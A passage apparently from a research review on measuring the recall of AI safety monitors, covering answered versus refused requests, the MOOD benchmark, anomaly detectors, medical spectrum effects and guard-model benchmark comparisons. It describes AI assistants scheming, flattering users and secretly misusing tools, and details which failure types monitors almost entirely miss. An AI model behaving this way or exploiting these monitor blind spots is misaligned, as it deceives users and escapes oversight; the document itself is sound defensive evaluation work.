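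We don't know what share of harmful traffic resembles the indirect requests. Only 14 of the 647 originals were indirect, and a language model wrote the rest of the indirect versions. The gap between the monitors depends heavily on this share. If 5% of harmful requests were indirect and the rest direct, 9.3 of every 100 harmful requests would get past Llama Guard 3 and be answered, compared with 7.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard. If half were indirect, the figures would be 28.7 and 15.1. Real traffic may contain more indirect requests than benchmarks, which contain few, because people whose blunt requests were refused have a reason to try softer wording.

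Gemma answered only 12 of the blunt requests, so the results for them are much weaker evidence than the other results. A recall of 75% on these requests means 9 of 12, with a confidence interval from 43% to 95%.

The results also depend on the protected model. Karne repeated the guard tests with Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. The ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered requests fell from 6.4 to 3.4 for Llama Guard 3, from 2.1 to 1.4 for Qwen3Guard, and from 1.1 to 1.0 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The guards' scores did not change. The ratios fell because Qwen3-32B answers more requests, including some that are easy to recognise as harmful, which raises recall on the answered group.

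Other models differ even more. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tests a way to make models refuse more harmful prompts in less widely used languages, in which a classifier decides which prompts are harmful. Of the harmful prompts that the models still answered, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% for a Qwen model, 50.3% for a Llama model and 6.3% for a Gemma model. Recall on answered requests is therefore not always low, and an operator can infer little about one model from another model's figure.

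### A proposal under the BELLS post

A commenter had already asked for a similar metric under *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post by the French AI safety centre CeSIA about its BELLS benchmark for monitors. The commenter wanted "recall on very harmful questions that the policy answers", measured at a very low false-positive rate on real traffic. The policy here is the model that the monitor protects.

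The comment responded to the post's criticism of monitors that flag every jailbreak, even one that asks for a recipe. The commenter argued that this hardly matters, because ordinary users do not use jailbreaks. Flagging jailbreaks could be a reasonable defence against unsophisticated attackers if the model refuses harmful requests that do not use a jailbreak.

The BELLS team replied that some people write convoluted prompts for harmless purposes such as fiction, and that a good monitor should distinguish these from harmful prompts. They agreed with the point about unsophisticated attackers but said existing monitors were too unreliable, since even Llama Guard 4 did badly on many plainly harmful questions. They did not address the proposed metric, which counts misses on plainly harmful questions only if the model answers them. The Llama Guard 4 result alone therefore does not settle the disagreement.

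The post gives a reason to expect that some monitors could do well by the commenter's standard. It reports that leading models in early 2025 often answered questions that they called harmful when asked to classify them. A monitor built from such a model would catch some of the requests that the model answers.

Karne's study does only part of what the commenter asked for. It measures recall on answered requests and sets thresholds on real prompts, but it doesn't single out very harmful requests. A 1% false-positive rate also may not count as very low for a service with millions of users. At a 0.1% rate, Qwen3Guard caught none of the 340 answered indirect requests, and WildGuard missed 298 of the 344 flipped requests.

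### Reasons to keep measuring overall recall

Recall on answered requests goes out of date whenever the model changes. Larsen found that refusals ranged from 78.5% of responses for Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Qwen3 8B on the same harmful prompts. A developer can also change what counts as a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe instead of simply refusing or complying according to the user's intent, so it may give a general answer to a request that an earlier model refused. Overall recall on a fixed set of requests doesn't depend on these changes, at least for monitors that read only the text, so it is more useful for comparing guards that will protect many models.

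Flags on refused requests can also prevent later harm by giving the operator evidence about an account. Someone who wants a harmful answer may try several wordings, and the monitor can flag each one. If the results were independent, a monitor that catches 63% of refused requests, as WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did at the indirect level, would flag at least one of three refused attempts about 95% of the time. That assumption is too optimistic for versions of the same request. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk levels in its monitoring systems, and it can restrict or ban an account for repeated attempts to get prohibited help. An operator that only blocks individual requests doesn't get this benefit.

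A monitor is also a backup in case the model's refusals fail. If a jailbreak makes the model answer requests it used to refuse, recall on those requests starts to matter. Recall measured on the plainly worded versions is a poor estimate of recall on the jailbroken ones, because the jailbreak may also hide the request from the monitor.

It takes little extra work to report recall on both groups, along with the share of requests that the model answers. Karne needed about 15,500 Gemma responses and an automatic judge to label them. To repeat the text guard test for a new model, a tester needs only new responses and labels, because the guards' scores stay the same. Activation probes also need retraining, because they use the protected model's activations.

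## Experiment: recall on types of failure missing from the monitor's training data

A monitor can have high recall on the kinds of harm in its training data and almost none on other kinds. Benchmarks rarely reveal this, because testers build them from kinds of harm developers already know about. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD to measure recall on unfamiliar failures. The paper's main guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data, but its recall averaged 31.3% on seven types of failure missing from that data.

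### Why a benchmark of known failures is not enough

Suppose a monitor has a recall of K on the types of harm in a benchmark, and a share u of the harmful cases in real traffic belongs to other types. The monitor's overall recall is (1 − u)K if it catches none of those other cases and (1 − u)K + u if it catches all of them. With K at 90% and u at 20%, overall recall could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. Adding more cases of the known types makes the estimate of K more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

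Adding newly discovered failures to the benchmark helps only for a while, because developers can train the next guard model on the benchmark once it is public. Testers also can't easily tell whether a failure is new to a particular guard model, because developers train these models on very large safety datasets.

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors. They excluded seven known types of failure from the training data and used them as test sets. The underlying language models' pretraining data probably described some of these failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that a monitor learns which behaviour counts as harmful mostly from later training, which they controlled.

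### Training data, test sets and audit

The researchers trained the guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote answers with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second scored how harmful each answer really was. The researchers built guards from six base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and gave the fullest results for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

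Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. Only about 21 conversations score above it, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.5%.

To check for leaks, they gave a language model a description of each failure type and asked whether sampled conversations matched it. At least 92.8% of the test conversations matched their own type. For six of the seven types, at most 4% of the training conversations matched, but for the seventh, controlling behaviour, 7.8% of the guard's training conversations did.

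The guard's recall on controlling behaviour may not show its recall on an unfamiliar type of failure, because its training set may include real examples of that behaviour. The judge matched 7.8% of the training set, or about 6,600 conversations, to this type. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge, but even if nine tenths were mistakes, the training set would still contain more than 600 real examples.

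### Recall by failure type

These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Test set | What the assistant does | Cases | Trained guard | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe cases | Gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 784 | 90.8% | 50.1% |
| Controlling behaviour | Steers the user towards self-damaging actions | 1,499 | 82.7% | 13.8% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 49.9% | 20.2% |
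| Jailbreaks | Answers disguised harmful requests | 583 | 46.3% | 33.2% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its visible reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1% | 10.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool against the user's interests without saying so | 1,488 | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed call worked | 1,458 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.0% | 1.3% |

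The paper gives the trained guard's average recall as 38.8%, but that figure includes the familiar cases as an eighth set. The average over the seven held-out types alone is 31.3%.

The guard caught none of the 1,998 cases of insecure code, and the guards built on the other five base models caught none either. The guard also missed nearly all the deceptive tool use. In one conversation, a user asks whether 17 is a prime number. The assistant first emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone, then answers the question without mentioning the email. Feng and colleagues suggest that guards learn to treat every tool call as safe because the calls in the training data are harmless.

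The prompted model in the last column is Gemma 2 9B, which Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow general instructions, without specialised safety data. They asked it to score each conversation from 0 to 100 against written rules. It rated some safe conversations as very unsafe, so keeping false positives to 1% required a strict threshold. At that threshold, it missed half of even the familiar unsafe cases.

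### How the failure mix can reverse a ranking

Overall recall is the same kind of weighted average as for answered and refused requests, with one term for each failure type:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Here w₁ is the first type's share of the harmful cases and R₁ is the recall on that type. With the trained guard's results, a tester could get any overall recall from 0.0% to 82.7% by choosing the mix of held-out types.

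The mix can also change which monitor looks better. Suppose a test set contains only controlling behaviour, with share c, and hidden tool calls. The trained guard and the prompted model have equal recall when

0.827c + 0.028(1 − c) = 0.138c + 0.147(1 − c)

which gives c = 0.119 / 0.808, or about 15%. If half of the cases are controlling behaviour, the trained guard leads by 43% to 14%. If only 5% are, the prompted model leads by 15% to 7%. Both monitors and both thresholds are the same in the two test sets.

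This isn't a good reason to choose the prompted model. With the other five base models, the same method caught nothing in any test set, probably because more than 1% of safe conversations tied for the worst score.

The ranking of more widely used guards can also change with the mix of failure types. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested two of Meta's guards at their usual settings. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of directly harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.7% and 48.5%. In a test set of those two types, Llama Guard has the higher recall only if directly harmful requests make up more than about 24% of the cases. Llama Guard also flagged more harmless prompts, 3.0% compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. Setting both to the same false-positive rate would move the 24% crossover point, but Llama Guard would probably still catch more of the directly harmful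 requests and Prompt Guard 2 more of the jailbreaks.

### Averaging over types or over cases

The trained guard's average recall is 31.3% when the seven held-out failure types are weighted equally. It is similar, at 29.6%, when averaged over their 10,235 cases, which gives more weight to types with more examples.

The average over cases and the average over types could easily have been far apart. If Feng and colleagues had generated 10,000 examples of controlling behaviour instead of 1,499, the average over cases would have been 54%, even with the same guard and the same recall on each type. The average over types would still have been 31.3%.

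The average over types depends on how the tester divides failures into types. Hidden tool calls and missing tools are both forms of deception about tool use, so a tester could combine them into one type. That would raise the average to 36.3%, because two results near zero would then count as one.

An average over failure types summarizes a benchmark like MOOD better than an average over examples, because one large, easy test set can't dominate the result. Neither average estimates recall in deployment, because that requires weighting each type's recall by its share of the failures in real traffic.

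### Adding anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector flags conversations that differ from the training data, whether or not they look harmful. Feng and colleagues tested whether such detectors could catch failures that the guard had not learned to recognise.

One detector used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The researchers trained the model on safe conversations, so text unlike those conversations should have high perplexity. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the average for safe training conversations, accounting for how much activations vary among those conversations. The researchers multiplied the anomaly score by a weight and added the result to the guard's score. They used the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe cases.

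| Monitor (Gemma 2 9B) | Recall, familiar cases | Average recall, seven held-out types | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 91.1% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

With the familiar cases included, as in the paper, the two detectors together raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. The gain varied by base model, from 0.4 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B to 7.5 for Qwen2.5 32B. Gemma 2 9B improved mostly on jailbreaks (from 46.3% to 70.0%), scheming and sycophancy. Recall on hidden tool calls, missing tools and insecure code stayed below 3%. Perplexity works poorly on tool calls because only a few words in the conversation are unusual, and averaging over the whole text hides them.

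Loosening the threshold can raise recall almost as much. When the threshold let the guard alone flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall by the paper's measure was 44.1%.

The last column shows that the detectors can also flag safe conversations that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data, and the guard with both detectors flagged 97.8% of them. The 1% false-positive rate doesn't include these errors because it covers only familiar conversations. If 2% of a service's harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili text, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 97.8%, or 2.9%.

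Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector cut its false-positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6%. Average recall by the paper's measure stayed at 44.8%. The researchers conclude that developers can easily remove such false positives once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

That seems right for a language, which an operator will notice quickly. It is less clear for the many small groups of unusual conversations in real traffic, because someone would have to find and check each group. MOOD also has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the 20 examples make the detector miss more harm in that language.

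### Training on more varied failures

Developers could also train guards on more types of failure and hope that the guards generalise to the rest. To test this, Feng and colleagues added MOOD's test sets to the training data. For each type, they trained six guards, each with one of the other types added, and counted the cases that at least one of the six caught. They then trained one guard with all six other types added.

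| Held-out type | Original guard | Any of six guards, one added type each | One guard, six added types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

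The comparison between the last two columns is meant to separate the effect of variety from that of similarity between types. Training on one kind of deceptive tool use helps with the other, and both columns include that benefit. If variety itself helps, the single guard should do better than the six separate ones. It did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

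The test is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards could flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard could flag only 1%.

The gain over the original guard is also larger than the paper's conclusion suggests. Training on six more types of failure raised average recall on the held-out type from 31.3% to 51.8%, while adding both anomaly detectors to the original guard raised it to 39.2%. With each of the other five base models, the same training raised average recall by 11 to 17 percentage points, again more than the detectors did. Some of the gain may come simply from training on more than 8,000 extra harmful conversations.

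False positives are a more serious concern. The added test sets contained only harmful conversations, so a guard could learn to flag tool use itself. MOOD has no test set of harmless tool calls, so such a guard would gain recall without any measured increase in false positives. The same problem affects the anomaly detectors, which could flag tool calls or code just for being unusual.

### Other monitors tested on unfamiliar harm

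Fomin found a similar drop for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when it was trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used as the test set. A separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a probe can partly rely on a dataset's format or style rather than on whether the prompt is malicious.

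Leaving a whole type of attack out of the training data reduced the probe's performance much more on directly harmful requests than on jailbreaks. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain only directly harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when one of the two datasets was still in its training data, and 44.6% when neither was. For jailbreaks, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.8%. Recall also varied within a type. With only the tested dataset left out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench.

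*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) gives evidence that guards can generalise well to new topics. The researchers removed four topics from a small guard's training data. F1 stayed at 98.9 for disinformation, fell from 89.9 to 88.9 for fraud and illegal activities, and rose from 98.7 to 100 for violence. The only large drop was for copyright violations, from 87.3 to 62.2. If all the copyright test prompts are unsafe, there can be no false positives, and this drop corresponds to a fall in recall from about 77% to 45%.

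The result was probably better because the removed topics resembled what remained. A request for help with violence has much in common with other openly harmful requests, but a conversation in which an assistant secretly sends an email does not. A monitor for robot arms in *WAtcher* (2026) shows the same pattern. It caught 84.7% of familiar hazards and an average of 61.3% of hazards from families left out of training. It caught 78% of collisions with a table after learning from collisions with objects, but only 44% of cases where an object gradually slipped from the robot's grip.

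### Limits of the MOOD results

Language models wrote most of MOOD's test conversations, which may be more extreme than real failures. In one scheming example, the assistant writes out its plan to lead the user into danger. A real system that hid its plan would be harder to catch, so the guard's 37.1% recall on scheming may be higher than its recall on real scheming would be.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one jailbreak example, the user asks in code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, but the answer only describes how such systems work and how crews keep them safe. In one conversation labeled sycophantic, the model gives an ordinary reply about a recipe for parmesan puffs. When a guard lets such cases pass, MOOD counts them as misses even though the answers are harmless.

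The monitors are small and had much narrower training than commercial guards, so their 0.0% recall on insecure code doesn't predict how a current commercial guard would do, since it may have trained on similar examples. Larger guards generally did better. Average recall by the paper's measure rose from 29.3% for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 36.0% for Qwen2.5 32B, though recall on scheming fell from 35.8% to 24.8%. For commercial guards too, high recall on familiar harm is probably a poor guide to recall on other types.

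The researchers also chose the seven types themselves, and a different seven could give a very different average. The seven are not a random sample of all possible failures, because failures that nobody has thought of could not be included. Even if they were a random sample, the spread between them would put the 95% confidence interval for the average at roughly 2% to 60%.

### Sensitivity and case mix in medical tests

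In medicine, a test's sensitivity depends on which patients researchers study, which is known as the spectrum effect. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the population the patients belong to.

A study of 6,099 adults at a walk-in COVID-19 testing site shows how a test's overall sensitivity depends on the mix of infected people tested. *Implementation and Accuracy of BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen COVID-19 Test* reports a sensitivity of 87% for people with symptoms, 71% for people without, and 81% overall. By the mixture formula, about 62% of the infected people must have had symptoms, although only 11% of everyone tested did. Among people without symptoms, sensitivity was 82% for those who reported a possible exposure and 64% for those who did not, so the overall figure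 would have been 64% if only that last group had come.

The pattern holds across products and sites. *Rapid point of care antigen tests for diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2*, a review of 152 studies, found that sensitivity averaged 73.0% in people with symptoms and 54.7% in people without. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, a dipstick test for urinary infections had a sensitivity of 92% in patients whose symptoms made infection likely and 56% in the others, though the second figure is very uncertain. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, studies that recruit people with symptoms can overstate how well a tuberculosis test will work in community screening.

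*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests in patients whom a doctor had referred to a specialist and in patients who had not been referred. Sensitivity was not consistently higher in referred patients, even though they should have clearer signs of disease. A simple correction that assumes lower sensitivity wherever cases are less obvious, as the earlier examples might suggest, would therefore be unreliable.

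All seven tests based on signs and symptoms had higher sensitivity in patients without a referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points. Ultrasound for inflamed sinuses had sensitivity 22 points lower in patients without a referral. Many of the differences could be due to chance, but the results give no general formula for converting sensitivity from one group of patients to another.

Researchers therefore have to measure sensitivity in each patient group or describe their patients well enough for readers to judge the difference. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the STARD guideline for reporting diagnostic studies recommends describing participants in detail, including how severe their disease was. The equivalent for a monitor benchmark is to report the number of cases and recall for each failure type, and state which types were in the monitor's training data.

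## Comparisons of guard models across public benchmarks

Recall for the same guard model varies widely across recent benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests in one test and 43.2% in another. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose the harmless cases, labelled the harmful ones and set the threshold.

### Seven evaluations

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall. *Safety-Flag* (Hu) tested both guard models and general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of seven public datasets. AutoMonitor-Bench (Yang and colleagues) tests whether language models can recognise misbehaviour in an AI's answers.

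*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tests 33 systems from 17 developers for a successor to the BELLS benchmark. Kang and colleagues built Poly-Guard from more than 150 policy documents. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard from Reflection AI and tests it on the company's own benchmark, Iris Safety Evaluations (ISE), and on ten public test sets.

| Benchmark | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Share harmful | What the monitor judges |
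|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 43,393, of which 73% are from RealToxicityPrompts and 27% from BeaverTails | 35,938 texts from RealToxicityPrompts with lower toxicity scores | 55% | Prompts |
| Safety-Flag | About 700 from seven public datasets | About 700 from the same datasets | 50% | Prompts, statements or prompt-response pairs |
| AutoMonitor-Bench | 1,505 answers with safety violations, sycophancy or cheating | 1,505 acceptable answers to the same tasks | 50% | Request and response |
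| BELLS | 330 plain requests and 4,165 jailbreak versions | 330 ordinary requests | 50% of plain requests | Requests |
| BELLS-O, content moderation | 1,100 requests; 1,000 responses | 300 clearly harmless requests; 300 responses | 79%; 77% | Requests; responses |
| Poly-Guard | Generated items that each break a specific rule | Rewritten versions that comply with the rule | About 50% | Statements, requests and conversations |
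| ISE | 1,479 requests; 1,040 responses | 1,716 requests; 3,298 responses | 46%; 24% | Requests; responses |

The benchmarks also label and score these cases differently. A default verdict is a monitor's output at its standard settings.

| Benchmark | Label policy | Threshold | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | Labels from the source datasets; for RealToxicityPrompts, a toxicity score above 0.5 | Default verdict | Recall |
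| Safety-Flag | Labels from the source datasets | Default verdict | Miss rate, false-positive rate, F1 |
| AutoMonitor-Bench | Existing labels, known correct answers or two experts, depending on the type | Default verdict | Miss rate, false-positive rate |
| BELLS | GPT-4 labels with human review; borderline requests don't count | Default verdict | One score that combines recall and the false-positive rate |
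| BELLS-O | The testers' own 11 categories; no borderline cases | Default verdict | Recall, false-positive rate, speed, cost |
| Poly-Guard | More than 1,000 rules from published policies | Default verdict | F1, recall, false-positive rate |
| ISE | Reflection AI's 14-category policy | Default verdict, then limits of 5% and 10% of safe items | F1, recall at each limit |

Only the ISE tests hold every monitor to the same false-positive limit.

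### What counts as harmless

The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall in the 14-guard comparison, at 83.97%. Its precision was 68.79%, which means it also flagged about 46% of the harmless samples. In BELLS-O, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged none of the 300 harmless requests.

Much of this gap comes from differences in the harmless samples. Harsh and colleagues took all of theirs from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and counted a text as safe if its toxicity score was 0.5 or lower, so many of their safe texts are probably somewhat offensive. Waibl and colleagues used only plainly benign requests, so their result is weak evidence about harmless requests that look suspicious. With 300 cases, the actual false-positive rate could also still be as high as 1.2%.

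Poly-Guard has much harder harmless cases, because Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful item to comply with the rule while keeping the same topic. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of the 19 monitors on legal risks, 86.6%, but its F1 was only 0.62. On a balanced set, this means it flagged roughly 92% of the harmless items. A monitor that flagged everything would have a slightly higher F1, 0.67.

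Benchmarks also differ in how they score harmless requests inside a jailbreak, such as a cooking question wrapped in an elaborate role-play. BELLS leaves them out of its score, while BELLS-O counts them as harmless. Lakera Guard, a commercial monitor, had a false-positive rate of 10.1% in BELLS and 81.9% on the jailbreak datasets in BELLS-O. Lakera may have changed the product between the two tests, but Waibl and colleagues found the same tendency to flag these requests in every specialised jailbreak detector they tested.

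### Labels for prompts and labels for responses

Harsh and colleagues say they evaluated only prompts, but many of their labels depend on text that follows the prompt. BeaverTails labels prompt-response pairs, as Hu notes, so an innocent question with a dangerous answer would count as harmful. For RealToxicityPrompts, Harsh and colleagues averaged the toxicity of the prompt and its continuation.

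If the guards were given only the prompts, some of the prompts counted as misses contained nothing harmful. Measured recall would then be too low, though it is unclear by how much.

ISE and BELLS-O avoid this problem by having separate test sets for requests and responses. In both, the monitor sees the request when it judges a response. Waibl and colleagues generated all their responses with an uncensored model and reviewed 200 of the 1,000 harmful ones by hand, so they checked the response labels less thoroughly than the request labels.

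### Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard in several tests

Qwen3Guard labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Testers count controversial items as flagged in strict mode but not in loose mode. The recall figures for ISE below are calculated from F1 and the number of false positives, except at the 5% limit.

| Test | Model size and mode | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh and colleagues | 4B, strict | 84% | 46% |
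| Harsh and colleagues | 4B, loose | 47% | 7% |
| BELLS-O, requests | 8B, strict | 95% | 0% |
| BELLS-O, responses | 8B, strict | 96% | 0% |
| ISE, requests | 8B, strict | 86% | 29% |
| ISE, requests | 8B, loose | 50% | 6% |
| ISE, requests, 5% limit | 8B, strict | 43% | At most 5% |
| ISE, responses | 8B, strict | 71% | 6% |
| ISE, responses | 8B, loose | 50% | 2% |

Switching Qwen3Guard between strict and loose mode changed its recall on prompts by 36 or 37 points in both tests that compared them. Harsh and colleagues chose strict mode because they consider misses worse than false positives. In loose mode, it would have ranked 10th of 14 instead of first, but it would still have beaten Llama Guard 4, which caught 33% of harmful samples and flagged 11% of harmless ones.

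Results also depend on the test cases. The same 8B model in the same mode has a recall of 95% on BELLS-O requests and 86% on ISE requests, with false-positive rates of 0% and 29%. The main reason is probably that ISE includes borderline requests, both harmful and harmless, while BELLS-O excludes them, although the two benchmarks also differ in their categories of harm.

Llama Guard 4's recall varies even more. In the 14-guard comparison, it caught 92.9% of StrongREJECT prompts, 63.1% of BeaverTails items and 22.0% of the harmful texts from RealToxicityPrompts. On plain requests in BELLS, its recall averages 63% over eleven categories of about 30 requests each, ranging from 43% for privacy to 87% for fraud. On Poly-Guard, its recall ranges from 75.9% for cybersecurity to 3.4% for breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

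Differences in label policy probably account for much of this. Llama Guard 4's list of 14 hazards doesn't include profanity. The model caught 81% of the samples that Harsh and colleagues classed as violence and 12% of those they classed as profanity. Letting most of the profanity through may be correct under the developer's policy.

Overall recall depends on how many of the harmful cases come from each dataset. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the harmful cases in that comparison, so the overall ranking mostly reflects performance on that dataset. If the four source datasets were weighted equally, Nemotron Safety would rank first and Qwen3Guard sixth. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the StrongREJECT prompts, which placed it 11th of 14 on that dataset.

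### Nearly equal F1, very different recall at a 5% limit

On ISE requests, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has an F1 of 88.5%, and Iris has 88.8%. When each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%.

Ovalle and colleagues gave DeepSeek their policy and let it reason before giving a verdict. They calculated the score by dividing the probability of a "violating" verdict by the combined probability of the two possible verdicts. After reasoning, the model usually gives one verdict almost all the probability, so most scores are close to 0 or 1. Safe requests that it wrongly flags score about as high as harmful ones it correctly flags, so raising the threshold removes correct flags along with false ones.

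By default, DeepSeek flags 148 of the 1,716 safe requests, or 8.6%, and catches about 1,291 of the 1,479 harmful ones. The 5% limit allows only 85 false flags, so the threshold has to remove at least 63. This also removes about 602 correct flags, leaving 689. Discarding flags at random to meet the limit would keep about 741 correct flags, so the scores did not help identify the false flags among the flagged requests.

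Iris produces a score directly, without writing reasoning. By default it flags 199 safe requests and catches about 1,340 harmful ones. Meeting the same limit on false flags removes at least 114 of these but only about 180 of the correct ones.

At a 10% false-positive limit, the gap almost disappears, with 88.6% recall for Iris and 87.3% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's default verdicts already meet that limit, so it loses no recall. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B also flags only 4.8% of safe requests by default, so its threshold barely has to change to meet the 5% limit. At that limit it catches 66.1% of harmful requests, far more than DeepSeek, although its F1 is 12 points lower than DeepSeek's.

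For models with clustered scores, recall at a given limit depends heavily on whether the default verdicts fall just above or just below that limit. A 5% limit is still the right test for an operator who can tolerate no more than 5%. Reporting recall at several limits would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of limit.

The amount of reasoning also affects recall. In the main comparison, Ovalle and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their highest setting. At a lower setting, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit instead of 66.1%, which reduces Iris's lead over the next best model from 12.5 points to 8. Its recall on responses rose from 39.5% to 57.2%. Less reasoning did not help every model.

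Default verdicts can also change with the wording of the prompt. Hu asked models to answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", then swapped the letters. On a set of moral judgments, the swap raised the recall of the small model OLMo-2-7B from 20% to 98% and its false-positive rate from 3% to 73%. Yang and colleagues found that monitors that had to quote evidence for a flag missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

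### Relabelling the public test sets

Ovalle and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judge every item in ten public test sets by Reflection AI's policy. They removed an item if both models disagreed with its label. This removed 16.0% of the requests and 16.2% of the responses.

The filter removed 16% of all items, but almost nine tenths of those were labeled harmful, so it had a disproportionate effect on recall. It removed about a third of the harmful items and 3% of the safe ones. In HarmBench, where all 239 requests count as harmful, it removed 100. Iris's recall on HarmBench, calculated from its F1 score, rose from 63% to 99% after filtering.

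The researchers then made class-balanced versions of the filtered sets by repeating items with the rarer label. Each view of the data has a different leader by average F1:

| Model | Requests: original | Filtered | Balanced | Responses: original | Filtered | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | **0.819** | 0.874 | 0.906 | **0.853** | 0.904 | 0.938 |
| Iris | 0.816 | 0.941 | **0.949** | 0.820 | 0.933 | **0.953** |
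| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.779 | **0.942** | 0.935 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.943 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.932 | 0.778 | **0.939** | 0.949 |

Shieldstral, a small guard model from Mistral AI, ranks first with the original labels. After filtering, it falls to sixth of seven on requests and fifth on responses. Iris ranks first only in the balanced view, which also leaves out HarmBench requests because there are no safe requests to balance them.

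The filter favours the two judges, which are also among the models being compared. If both label a harmful item safe, the filter removes it, so it can't count as a miss for either. Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered results depend on the judges' decisions, so they also report results on the full sets.

A similar concern applies to ISE. Reflection AI wrote the policy, trained Iris to apply it, and built the main test set. Most competing models only received the policy in a prompt, and Qwen3Guard used its own policy. Iris's lead on ISE shows that a guard can learn its developer's policy well, but it is weaker evidence of how Iris would perform under another company's policy. Iris has no clear advantage when scored against the original public labels.

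Some public labels seem to be wrong or unusual by most standards. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. On Aegis, the models agreed with each other on nearly all 25 items but with the dataset's labels on only about 20. The Iris filter removed 20% of the requests from a later version of Aegis, more than from any other request set except HarmBench. The two findings are consistent, but both rely on language models as judges.

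The cut-off for counting a text as harmful can greatly affect measured recall. When Harsh and colleagues raised the toxicity score required from 0.5 to 0.7, Llama Guard 4's recall rose from 33% to 50%, although its verdicts did not change. Most of the rise comes from a change in how much each dataset contributes to the harmful texts. Three quarters of the RealToxicityPrompts texts that counted as harmful at 0.5 no longer do at 0.7, so the other datasets, on which Llama Guard 4 has higher recall, grow from 27% to 61% of the harmful texts. This shift alone would raise its recall to about 47%.

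### Overlap with training data

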